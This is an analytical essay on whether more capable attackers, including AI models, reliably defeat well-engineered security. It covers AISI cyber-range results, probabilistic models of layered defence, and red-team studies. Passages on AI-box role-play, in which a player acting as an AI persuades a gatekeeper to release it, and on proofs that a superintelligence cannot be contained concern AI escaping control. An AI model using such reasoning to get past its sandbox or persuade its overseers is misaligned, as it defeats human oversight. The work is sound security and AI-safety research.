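# Does greater general capability reliably defeat well-engineered security controls?

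## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Computer security is the practice of protecting systems, data and networks from unauthorised people and programs. Its practitioners have always known that attackers differ in skill, tools, time and money; a teenager has far less of these than an intelligence service. AI systems can now carry out whole attacks by themselves, and their abilities change from month to month. This gives researchers some hope of finding out how much an attacker's growing capability weakens defences that competent people built with care.

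The public evidence is mixed. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, spent five months designing, building and securing a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Two OpenAI models then broke into it in every completed run. But no one has published a practical attack on the full Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the cipher behind much everyday encryption, in the quarter-century since it became a standard. The proved parts of seL4, a small operating-system core, have also withstood years of expert scrutiny.

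### Three claims

People who argue about this often run three claims together.

- Rising success: against a fixed defence, a more capable attacker succeeds more often.
- No limit: for any defence whatever, some level of capability defeats it.
- Advantage at parity: attackers beat defenders who have the same capability as they do.

Some notation helps separate the three claims. Let p(c, d) be the chance that an attacker of capability c gets past defence d in a given time. Rising success means that p increases with c when d is fixed. "No limit" means that, for any fixed d, p approaches 1 as c grows. The parity claim is that p(c, d(c)) stays high as c grows, where d(c) is the defence that a defender of capability c would build. Rising success does not imply "no limit", because p could climb from 5% to 40% and stop there. "No limit" does not imply parity, because even if every fixed defence eventually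 fell, defenders with equal tools could keep rebuilding faster than attackers broke in.

Rising success is the easiest claim to test. An evaluator keeps the target, time and starting access fixed, changes the attacker, and counts the successes. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt at the network that its two successors always broke. The claim would be weakened if success stayed the same across attackers of widely different capability. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, gives a limited example from tests in which models attacked real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the lower tiers of difficulty, but neither model solved any challenge in the top tier. That result is hard to interpret, because the next model may solve some of those challenges.

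The no-limit claim is much harder to test. It covers every possible defence, so no number of broken systems can establish it. A surviving system does not refute it either, because a believer can always reply that the attacker was not capable enough. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) describes the underlying problem, which is that watching a system fail shows that it is insecure, but no observation shows that an arbitrary system is secure. A proof that no attack of a given kind exists under stated assumptions can count against the no-limit claim, provided there are also good grounds for thinking that the assumptions hold in the machines people actually use. Those grounds matter as much as the proof, because if proved systems kept being broken through failures of their assumptions, the no-limit claim would still be close to right as practical advice, even though it was mathematically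 wrong.

Testing the parity claim requires an active defender. Good evidence would come from matched trials, with the same model and budget on both sides, or from field data comparing how fast defenders repair flaws with how fast attackers exploit them. So far there are mostly forecasts. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, a report from the AI company Anthropic on its own model, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) expect defenders to gain more in the long run because they can fix bugs before new code ships, though attackers may gain more at first. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is less optimistic. He warned in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. That unequal freedom could give attackers an advantage even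 if both sides had identical models. Martin also notes that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, while no comparable rise in attacks had yet appeared.

### Who holds the strong claim

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky have come closest to the no-limit claim. Both warn against trusting any form of confinement to hold an AI far more intelligent than its builders. Yudkowsky supported the warning with a role-play in which one person played the AI and another played a gatekeeper who had resolved not to release it. In the first two games the gatekeeper gave in. These results are evidence about persuading people, so they bear on locks and programs only where a person can open them. Yudkowsky also had a narrower aim than establishing the no-limit claim. He was answering people who said they could not imagine an AI persuading them.

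Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro reject the claim in its full form. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they argue that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. But they also think it very likely that a malicious AI would find and exploit the weaknesses of any system not proven secure. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) instead treats a proof of safety for an advanced AI as impossible, partly because no guarantee could cover an adaptive system in an unpredictable environment. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Proving something about an entire advanced AI is a far larger job than proving something about the small piece of software that confines it, so a person could consistently give up on the first while expecting the second.

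### What "reliably" demands

A single break shows that a defence can fail, but reliable defeat requires success across many targets and over repeated attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an earlier and weaker AISI network from start to finish. It did so in 3 of its 10 attempts, and AISI recorded an average of 22 completed steps out of 32. That is unreliable per attempt, but an unwatched attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. This calculation no longer applies when someone is watching, because the first failure may raise the alarm.

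An average success rate does not show how much success varies between targets. On Irregular's real-world challenges, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 63% of the time in the easy tier, 30% in the medium tier and 39% in the hard tier. More attempts would not necessarily raise these rates to 100%, because the model may succeed nearly always on some targets and never on others.

### The working vocabulary

The terms below recur throughout, always in the same sense. Most of the everyday examples come from one imaginary office building.

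| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker capability | What an attacker can do with its skill, tools, time and computing budget; for an AI, the model together with the software that runs it | A burglar's know-how, plus the drill and the free weekend |
| Security control | Any measure meant to stop, slow or detect an attack | A lock, a fence, a camera |
| Layered defence | Several controls in an arrangement that forces an attacker to get past more than one | A locked gate, then a locked door, then a safe |
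| Vulnerability | A flaw that could let someone break a system's security rules | A window latch that does not quite catch |
| Zero-day | A vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it | The same latch before the caretaker hears about it |
| Exploit | A working attack that uses a vulnerability | A bent wire that opens that latch from outside |
| Mitigation | A general protection that makes vulnerabilities harder to exploit without fixing them one by one | Bars across every window, whatever the state of its latch |
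| Foothold | Access an attacker already has inside a network | A former employee's badge that still opens the lobby |
| Red team | People with authority to attack a system in order to test it | Hired burglars who carry the owner's letter of permission |
| Active defender | A person or AI that watches for an attack and responds while it is under way | A night guard who hears glass break and locks the inner doors |
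| Cyber range | A simulated computer network for practising or measuring attacks | A mock-up building where firefighters train |
| Sandbox | An isolated environment meant to keep a program away from everything outside it | A closed room with no telephone, where a visitor may work |
| Safeguards off | Testing without the refusals and filters that a public AI model would have | Timing a delivery van with its speed limiter removed |
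| Formal verification | A computer-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification, under stated assumptions | A calculation that a floor will bear a stated load, provided the steel is the grade on the drawings |
| Work factor | The amount of computation it takes to break a cryptographic scheme by the best known attack | The number of combinations a thief must try on a safe, given the best shortcut anyone knows |

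### Judging the engineering before the attack

A control is "well-engineered" if its builders designed it against a stated threat model (a written account of who might attack, by what means, and what must stay safe) and someone reviewed it, hardened it or proved it correct before the attack. The definition does not depend on whether the control survived.

Judging whether a control was well engineered only after it has been broken makes the argument circular. A successful attack points to the mistake it exploited, so later inspection will nearly always find a flaw. If any such flaw means the control was badly engineered, then "well-engineered controls hold" is true by definition and can't help predict whether a control that nobody has attacked yet will hold. The no-limit claim, that enough capability defeats any control, can be protected in the same way by blaming every failed attack on the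 attacker's lack of capability. If both sides argue this way, evidence can't settle their disagreement.

Zero Energy is a fair case by this standard, because it was judged to be well engineered before the result was known. SpecterOps, a security firm, helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, admitted in a post quoted by Constantin that the institute had expected it to hold for much longer. Long survival alone is weaker evidence of good engineering. Carlini and colleagues describe a 27-year-old flaw that their model found in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security.

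Engineers can still learn from a break. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws on the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos to argue that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as scientific theories and even theorems do. After someone breaks the system, its builders find the assumption that failed and publish a narrower or stronger claim. The revision is honest so long as they put the new claim on record before the next attack and still count the old claim as a loss.

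### Hard barriers and friction

A security control can be a hard barrier or friction. A hard barrier removes an attack route if its assumptions hold. In an example from Anthropic's work on containing AI agents, passwords and keys never enter the sandbox, so nothing inside, however clever, can steal them from it. Friction leaves the route open but makes it slow, expensive or tedious to use. A four-digit padlock, for example, has 10,000 combinations. A person who tries one every five seconds needs about 14 hours to try them all, but a machine that tries 100 a second needs less than two minutes.

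Carlini and colleagues expect mitigations that rely mainly on friction to weaken considerably against attackers with AI help, because a model run at large scale quickly completes steps that would bore or exhaust a person. They expect hard barriers to remain important.

In practice, the line between hard barriers and friction is less clear. One of the report's own examples of a hard barrier is a technique that shuffles where an operating system's core sits in memory, so that an attacker who can alter memory does not know what to alter. This works only while the layout stays secret, and the report describes cases in which the model first used a separate flaw to learn the layout. A hard barrier can fail if any assumption it depends on is false. Conversely, cryptography shows that friction can be as effective as a hard barrier. Guessing a 128-bit key is friction in principle, since an attacker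 can always keep guessing, but at a billion billion guesses a second a full search would take about ten trillion years. An attacker a million times faster would still need ten million. More speed does raise the chance of success, as the rising-success claim predicts, but by too little to matter. A better mathematical method could matter more, because it could reduce the amount of work required.

### Kinds of evidence and how each can mislead

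Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, found little agreement among security researchers about what would make their field scientific, so this section explains what each kind of evidence can support. Mathematical models show what follows from their assumptions, but not whether real attackers behave as assumed. Proofs have a milder form of the same weakness, since they cover only the specification.

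Test results, with humans or with AI, depend on the targets and conditions the testers choose. AISI said its earlier ranges lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts, which made them easier to attack than a well-run company. Zero Energy had better controls but still had nobody watching for attacks. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that a mistake in Zero Energy's router also gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out that a test overstates ability if the model met the answers in training, and understates it if the testers fail to draw out what the model can do. Outside groups have reportedly got more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests had shown, by running them with better supporting software.

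Reports of real incidents avoid artificial conditions, but they include only what somebody noticed and chose to disclose. Most failed attempts go uncounted, so a list of breaches can't show how often attacks succeed. A rise in recorded attacks may reflect AI assistance, as Bengio and colleagues note, or better detection. Limits on disclosure also leave gaps in the record of newly found vulnerabilities. When Carlini and colleagues published in April 2026, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities they had found were still unpatched, so they could describe fewer than 1% of them.

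## What mathematical models say about capability and layered defence

The simplest model of layered defence gives an attacker some chance of getting past each control. Suppose an attacker must pass three controls and has a 10% chance against each. If the chances are independent, meaning that passing one control does not change the chance of passing the others, the probability of passing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. With a 30% chance against each control, the probability is 0.027. Tripling the attacker's chance at each control therefore makes a full breach 27 times as likely.

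The defender needs six layers instead of three to bring the stronger attacker's chance of success back down to about one in a thousand, and 66 layers to do the same against an attacker who passes each layer 90% of the time. The model clearly supports the rising-success claim. It can't settle the no-limit claim, because that depends on how close to certainty greater capability can push the chance of passing each layer, and those chances are inputs to the model. If even one layer is a hard barrier whose assumptions hold, the chance of passing that layer is zero, so the chance of passing all the layers is also zero.

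### Controls that fail together

Layers often share something, such as an administrator's password, a piece of code or a supplier. If there is a 2% chance that one shared flaw opens all three layers at once, the weaker attacker's chance of a breach is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 0.021, and the shared flaw accounts for roughly 95% of it. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness lowers the total only to 0.0201, while halving the chance of the shared flaw instead lowers it to 0.011.

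A shared flaw also changes how much an attacker gains from greater capability. If the chance of getting through each layer rises from 10% to 30%, the chance of getting through all of them slightly more than doubles, from 0.021 to 0.046. But a more capable attacker is probably better at finding shared flaws too. If the chance of finding one also triples, to 6%, the total is 0.085, about four times the original.

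In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) warn that claims that layers of defence fail independently are hard to justify and rarely, if ever, correct. Their evidence comes from research on software reliability. If two programs each fail once in a thousand uses and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in a million uses. In experiments, programs that different teams had written for the same job failed together far more often than independence would predict. Even so, systems that combined these programs were on average much more reliable than single programs.

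For two controls A and B, Littlewood and Strigini write the chance that both fail as

P(both fail) = Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here θ_A is the chance that A fails against one particular attack, and Q_A is the average of that chance over all possible attacks. The last term, the covariance, is positive when the same attacks tend to defeat both controls, and negative when each control is strong where the other is weak. In some of the software experiments, the covariance was much larger than the product before it.

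A small example shows how much the covariance can matter. Two intrusion detectors each miss 10% of attacks on average. Attacks come in two equally common kinds, and each detector misses 19% of the first kind and 1% of the second. Together they miss 1.81% of attacks, nearly twice the 1% that independence would give. If one detector is replaced with another that has the opposite weakness, the pair misses only 0.19%, even though each detector still misses 10% on average.

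The gap between the two pairs widens if the attacker can choose the type of attack. An attacker who sends only the first type gets past both similar detectors 3.6% of the time. Either type gets past the complementary pair 0.19% of the time, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing. Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend making each layer especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others, and measuring detectors separately for each type of attack.

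The internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find addresses and can substitute for one another, are another example. An attacker who must guess a separate password for each server has to do about 13 times the work. If all the servers share a hidden defect, an attacker who finds it once can break into all of them with little extra effort. If corrupting one server would corrupt the whole set, each additional server gives the attacker another way in.

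Some security engineers object to assigning probabilities to intrusions because attackers act deliberately. Littlewood and Strigini reply that a system's owner still doesn't know who will attack, when or how, so new intrusions look random to the owner. This reasoning works for novel intrusions, but once attackers know about a vulnerability, they may exploit it intensively until somebody fixes it, so the earlier rate no longer predicts future intrusions.

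### Retries, luck and learning

Retries also weaken layered defences, just as ten attempts raise a 30% chance of success to 97%. If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past each of three independent layers, a single attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, but a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the chance is 30% per layer, a hundred attempts are enough for about 94%.

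Retries help because each attempt is a fresh draw. Where no route exists, the chance of success stays at zero however many attempts the attacker makes. The same goes for the 2% chance of a shared flaw, which describes uncertainty about the system. Any particular system either has the flaw or lacks it, and repeated attempts do not put it there. (More attempts do help an attacker to find a flaw that exists.)

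Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, applies this reasoning to AI. Large automated attacks today mostly repeat one technique, so against a given target they tend to all succeed or all fail. AI agents that each invented a different attack would be making genuinely separate attempts. If n layers each fail with probability p, the chance that at least one of N such attempts gets through is

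L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N

When L is small, N is roughly L divided by pⁿ, so each extra layer multiplies by 1/p the number of attempts a defender can withstand at the same risk. In Lohn's example, ten layers that each fail 43% of the time keep the risk of a breach at 0.1% over five attempts. By the same formula, 25 such layers keep the risk below 0.1% over a million attempts. Lohn concludes that small increases in the number or quality of defences can make up for exponential increases in the number of attacks.

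Under this formula, defenders fare much worse when attackers become more skilled than when they become more numerous. With 25 layers and a million attempts, raising the chance of passing each layer from 43% to 60% increases the risk of at least one breach from under 0.1% to about 94%. Lohn acknowledges that weaker defences have the same effect as exponentially more attacks. The model therefore gives reason for optimism about large numbers of attackers at today's level of skill, but much less about attackers who become more skilled.

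Both calculations also assume that an attacker who passes two layers and fails at the third must start again from the beginning, but a foothold often lets an attacker keep its progress. Lohn calculates that if each layer stays broken once beaten, the attacker fails an average of n(1 − p)/p times before getting through. With three layers and a 10% chance of beating a layer on each try, that is 27 failures, compared with about a thousand for an attacker who has to start over. When the attacker keeps its progress, each extra layer adds to the expected number of failures instead of multiplying it.

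Detection can restore much of the protection the defender has lost, because each failed try is a chance to notice the attacker. Suppose an attacker passes each of n layers with probability p per try, a failed try goes unnoticed with probability u, and the defender ejects any attacker it notices and repairs whatever the attacker broke. The attacker then gets through all the layers unnoticed with probability (p / (1 − u(1 − p)))ⁿ. If the defender notices 5% of failed tries, an attacker with a 10% chance per try of passing each of three layers gets through 33% of the time, and one with a 30% chance gets through 72% of the time. If the defender notices half of failed tries, these figures fall to 0.6% and about 10%. The more capable attacker gains partly by failing less often, which gives the defender fewer chances to notice it.

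Lohn's own estimate for this case is more favourable to the defender, and appears too favourable. It assumes that 100,000 attackers face 15 layers, each layer takes about 20 attempts to break, and the defender notices 5% of attempts. Lohn puts the chance of even one breach at under 5%, but the calculation gives every attacker exactly the average number of failed attempts. In the model, many of the 100,000 attackers would get lucky and need far fewer. Including this variation raises each attacker's chance of success from about 1 in 2.2 million to about 1 in 22,000, which makes at least one breach nearly certain. The defender would need 22 layers to bring the chance back under 5%. Lohn's general conclusion still holds, since seven extra layers are enough, but the margin of safety is much smaller than in the original estimate.

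Lohn also models layers that delay attackers but never stop them, giving the defender time to detect the intrusion. If a defender detects intruders at rate λ and each layer delays an attacker for time τ, the chance of passing n layers unnoticed is e^(−λτn). Doubling the speed of both sides leaves that chance unchanged, although the attacker can then make more attempts in the same time. With five layers and λτ initially equal to 1, doubling only the attacker's speed raises the chance from 0.7% to 8%.

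This matters for the parity claim because the attacker's and defender's speed-ups largely cancel only if they are equal. Defenders can partly control the attacker's speed by requiring a person to approve risky actions, limiting how fast files leave the network, or locking accounts after failed log-ins. Attackers also often move slowly to avoid setting off alerts.

### Many ways in

Most systems have many entrances, and the attacker needs to get through only one. If there are 100 entrances, each protected by a single control that the attacker has a 10% chance of passing, a breach is almost certain. If the attacker must pass three such controls in a row at each entrance, and the controls are independent, the chance of a breach is under 10%. If the attacker's chance of passing each control then rises to 30%, the chance of a breach rises to about 94%.

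Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses the example of a city wall to analyse who maintains shared defences. If the city's safety depends on the builders' total effort, the builder with the most to gain relative to cost does the work and the others free-ride. If safety depends on the wall's lowest point, the builder with the least to gain relative to cost sets the height for everyone, because nobody benefits from building higher than the lowest section. Adding builders with varying costs makes the wall more reliable in the first case and less reliable in the second, where a larger group is likely to include someone with a lower ratio of benefit to cost.

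Varian also sketches a case in which an attacker works against the defender. If the defender has the lower ratio of cost to benefit, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the defender has to make as much effort as it can. In this sketch, a gradual fall in the cost of attacking could have no effect for a long time and then abruptly change the outcome.

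Experiments suggest that attackers of weakest-link systems often concentrate on a single target. In *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks*, Kovenock reports laboratory games in which players attacked or defended a set of targets. When the side that committed more resources to a target always won it, attackers concentrated on one randomly chosen target more than 80% of the time, as theory predicted. When committing more only improved the odds of winning, they still did so almost 45% of the time, although theory predicted that they would spread their resources evenly.

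The best-known argument for the attacker's advantage is in Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard*, which describes a hypothetical large product with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy, the attacker, tests the product for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, the defender, has 10 million hours, 10,000 times as many. After a year Paddy has found about one bug and Brian about 10,000, but there is only a 1% chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which doesn't match the stated rates. The corrected figures favour Paddy even more.)

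Anderson considers three ways out of this trap.

- Perhaps only 1% of the bugs affect security. This helps little, because Paddy can recruit 100 volunteers or trade information with other attackers.
- One change might remove a whole class of bugs. If half of the security bugs were of the same type, for example, a new compiler (the program that turns source code into software that runs) might deal with all of them.
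- The part of the system that security depends on could be small enough for its defenders to find every bug in it. Anderson doubted that the market would supply such systems soon, because they would make life harder for application developers.

In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor rejects as untrue and harmful the popular version of Anderson's argument, that attackers need one flaw while defenders have to be perfect. In a system with sandboxes, one flaw often gets an attacker only as far as the next barrier, so the attacker has to link several flaws together. Where defenders are watching, the attacker must also avoid every mistake. Gaynor considers defenders to be winning as long as breaking in undetected takes more resources than the prize is worth.

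Anderson's argument applies most strongly where a single bug leads straight to something valuable and nobody is watching, while Gaynor's applies where defenders have built layers and monitor them. But a defence that works by making attacks unprofitable is vulnerable if attacks become cheaper. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that many ordinary companies are in this position. There have been more vulnerable companies than skilled people to attack them, and AI reduces the need for skilled people. Greater capability could then lead to more breaches because more companies would be attacked, even if the success rate against each of them stayed the same.

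### When both sides improve

Anderson's example works because each side finds only a tiny share of the bugs. As Murphy and Stone explain, Garfinkel and Dafoe found in 2019 that further investment tends to help the attacker when both sides invest little, but the defender when both invest a great deal. An attacker can use any flaw that the defender has missed, but a fixed system has a limited number of flaws, and a defender who searches hard enough can find nearly all of them.

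A simple calculation shows the pattern. Suppose a system has N flaws. The attacker finds each one with probability a, and the defender finds and fixes each one first with probability d. Any given flaw is then open to the attacker with probability a(1 − d), and the chance of at least one opening is

1 − (1 − a(1 − d))^N

The table gives the results for 20 flaws when the two sides are equally good at finding them.

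| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Average number of openings | Chance of at least one opening |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 62% |
| 20% | 3.2 | 97% |
| 50% | 5 | 99.7% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 99.9% | 0.02 | 2% |

As attacker and defender both get better at finding flaws, the defender's position worsens until each finds half of them. It then improves, slowly at first. The defender is still worse off when each side finds 90% of the flaws than when each finds 5%, and most of the benefit comes only when hardly any flaws are left.

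The formula also shows how the three claims differ. If the defender finds 99% of the flaws and the attacker improves from finding half of them to finding all of them, the chance of an opening rises from 9.5% to 18.2%. Greater capability therefore helps the attacker, but the chance cannot exceed 18.2%, because even a perfect searcher cannot find flaws the defender has already removed. The parity claim holds in the middle of the table but not at the bottom.

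The size of the system matters too. With 2,000 flaws instead of 20, a defender who finds 99% of them is almost certain to leave an opening. The chance of an opening would fall back to 18% if each side found 99.99% of the flaws. This supports Anderson's suggestion to keep the critical part small.

The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- The number of flaws is finite. This is reasonable for any fixed piece of software, though nobody knows N for a large product.
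- The two sides find flaws independently. They may not, especially if both use the same AI model, but overlap helps the defender. If both found exactly the same flaws and the defender always fixed them first, no openings would remain. (Between layers of defence, overlap has the opposite effect and helps the attacker.)
- No new flaws appear. In practice, as Murphy and Stone point out, new features, suppliers' changes and even security fixes can all introduce flaws. If ten more appear and the defender searches for them just as thoroughly before release, the chance of an opening in the 99% case rises from 18% to 26%. A single new flaw that the defender releases without testing gives the attacker a 99% chance of an opening.
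- The defender repairs every flaw it finds before the attacker can use it.

The assumption of prompt repair fails most easily, because the people who find a flaw rarely control all the machines that have it. The software's maker has to write a patch, and then every customer has to install it. If both sides find 99% of the flaws but one in ten of the defender's repairs arrives too late, the chance of an opening rises from 18% to 90%. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. A policy is a weak guide to what a business does, but the figure suggests that many customers install patches far more slowly than the model requires. Murphy and Stone doubt that the scaling result is much use for such companies, since it assumes a defender who invests more as the threat grows.

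Nor does better technology necessarily move both sides along the table together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes the warning that AI developed for defence may also speed up offence, with effects on the balance that are hard to predict. A tool for finding flaws raises a as soon as attackers get it, whereas it raises d only after someone has repaired what it finds. (Whether repairs are keeping pace is a question for evidence about defenders' own use of AI.)

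The phrase "offence-defence balance" can mislead. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a companion work by Lohn, discusses how it can refer to how much each side spends, how much damage attacks do or how difficult they are. Lohn thinks asking which side the balance favours is probably not very useful, since the aim in either case is to shift it towards defence. The table above counts openings, but attackers could do more damage with fewer openings if they made better use of each one.

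### What computability theory rules out

The models above are probabilistic, but Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that total containment of a superintelligence (an AI far more intelligent than the most gifted people) is impossible in principle. If they are right, no engineering could guarantee that a sandbox would hold such a system.

Their proof builds on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can take any program and any input and always determine correctly whether the program will eventually stop. If a procedure of this kind existed, someone could write a program that applied it to itself and then did the opposite of the prediction. Alfonseca and colleagues extend the result from stopping to harm:

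1. Suppose that a checker exists which can take any program and any input and always determine correctly whether running the program will harm people.
2. Choose any program T. Write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program is harmful exactly when T stops, so the checker's verdict on it also reveals whether T stops.
4. Since T could be any program, the checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that this is impossible, so the checker cannot exist.

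The proof is sound, but it concerns programs in general. Alfonseca and colleagues apply it to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, on inputs as varied as the state of the world. They conclude that no single procedure can solve every instance of the containment problem. They also allow for approximate solutions, which at best would have an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero.

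The main objection is that engineers only need to know about the program they have built, so they don't need a procedure that works for every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, compares this to mathematical proof. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, a program that prints one sentence and stops is entirely predictable, even though predicting all programs is impossible.

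A proof about one system can succeed even where a general procedure is impossible, though it may take a lot of work. The busy beaver problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues discuss, is a good example. It concerns Turing machines, which are simple models of a computer that follow a fixed table of rules, and asks how long a machine with a given number of internal states can run before it stops. No general procedure can answer that for every number of states. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues noted that about 40 machines with five states were still unresolved. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) has since settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The proof covers 181,385,789 machines, determines whether each one stops, and establishes that the longest-running one to stop does so after 47,176,870 steps. The general problem remains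 unsolvable, and the methods needed grow more complex without limit as the number of states increases.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They accept that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, but they think those restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems such as epidemics and climate change. CSER replies that a highly capable AI could solve such problems without running arbitrary programs, and that its designers could build it not to run them. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) agree in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI model meets a given standard of behaviour, but they show that designers could assemble systems from operations already proved to meet it. They also propose requiring every system to stop within a finite number of steps.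 Neither argument establishes that anyone can build a superintelligence this way in practice, and CSER concedes that complex programs may remain very hard to predict.

The theorem also concerns a different kind of containment from the one security engineers build. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping a program when it would do harm and allowing it to run otherwise, which requires sorting harmful programs from harmless ones exactly. A sandbox can avoid this sorting by blocking every action outside a short approved list, including many harmless ones. Its designers then need to prove things only about the sandbox and the list. The impossibility proof itself relies on this kind of isolation, since its second step assumes that T can do no harm while it is running.

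Alfonseca and colleagues point out that complete isolation would mean giving up the benefits of having a superintelligence, and that any channel for communicating with it carries some risk. Their theorem does not determine how useful an AI could be behind a barrier that its builders had proved correct, or whether people would keep the barrier closed.

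## Human red teams and experiments with human attackers

The models take the attacker's chance of defeating each control as an input. Experiments with human attackers can measure that chance, and could in principle show how it changes as attackers become more skilled. But most researchers have varied the defence, not the attackers' skill.

### Watching people attack

In some early experiments of this kind at Chalmers University in Sweden, Jonsson and Olovsson invited undergraduates to attack a distributed computer system and continuously recorded what they did. In *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (1997), they propose that attackers go through three phases. In the learning phase, attackers are still finding their way around, and a companion paper, *Security intrusion process* (1997), attributes any breach at this stage mostly to luck. In the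 standard attack phase, they try methods that other people have already worked out, and breaches become much more frequent. Once those methods run out, attackers enter the innovative phase, in which they have to invent new ones and breaches become rare again.

During the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, so the chance of a breach in the next hour was the same whether the last one had happened five minutes or five hours earlier. Waiting times under this distribution vary a great deal. If the average wait were four hours, 22% of breaches would come within an hour of the previous one and 5% would take more than 12 hours. One quick breach is therefore weak evidence about how long it usually takes to breach a system.

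All the attackers were students, so the experiment can't compare strong attackers with weak ones. But the phases suggest that a system engineered without the well-known flaws would push attackers straight into the innovative phase, where Jonsson and Olovsson expected few successes.

Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues designed the Tularosa study, which they believed was the largest of its kind on professional red-teamers. Each participant spent a full day working alone on an identical copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines, playing a spying group that already had a foothold. About half of them also faced 50 decoys, which answered scans almost exactly as real machines would, but no exploit worked on them. About half of the participants, with or without decoys, received a short warning that there might be deception on the network. The network had no human defenders.

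*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed results from 123 of the 139 participants.

| Condition | Participants | Average number of successful exploits reported | People who took valuable files |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 9 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 4 |
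| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 2 |

People who faced decoys reported far fewer successful exploits. Fewer of them took files (6 people compared with 13), though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The warning alone had no significant effect on progress, but some people who received it blamed their failures on decoys that did not exist.

The decoys helped partly by wasting attackers' effort. When decoys were present, 52% of the commands that contained a machine's address targeted one. The decoys also revealed attacks early. Every participant who faced them set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful exploit of a real machine. Participants who had been warned set off their first alert after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for the others, apparently because they went looking for the deception. Legitimate users have no reason to touch a decoy,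 so these alerts produce few false alarms.

The researchers deliberately made the real machines weak, leaving a well-publicised flaw unpatched on several of them, and one participant who faced no decoys and had no warning reported taking over everything. The study is therefore good evidence that inexpensive decoys slow professionals down even on a badly maintained network, but much weaker evidence about what a more capable attacker would do. Participants rated their own skill at breaking into networks, averaging 2.9 out of 5, but Ferguson-Walter and colleagues did not relate those ratings to the results. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and also mistook several real machines for fakes. Others might have learned to tell them apart if they had been given more than a day, and more than half of the participants said that a typical job lasts a week or longer.

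The researchers made many comparisons and, for lack of space, left out those that were not significant, so results that barely reach significance may be due to chance. The count of exploits also depends on what participants chose to report during the day, and 13% of them sent no messages.

### Attackers who had built the same thing

Parker, Hicks and colleagues (2020) studied builders and attackers together in *Build It, Break It, Fix It*. In 2015 and 2016, 156 teams took part in three contests. Teams had about two weeks to write a program with stated security goals: a tamper-resistant log, a bank with a cash machine, or a multi-user database. They then had about two weeks to attack one another's programs, with access to the source code. A break counted only if the attackers supplied a test case that demonstrated it.

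The only significant predictors of whether anyone found a security flaw were the task and the programming language. The log was much easier to secure than the other two programs. Attackers found flaws in 17 of the 21 programs written in C or C++, which leave memory safety to the programmer. Programs in statically typed languages such as Java and Go, which catch many mistakes before a program runs, did much better.

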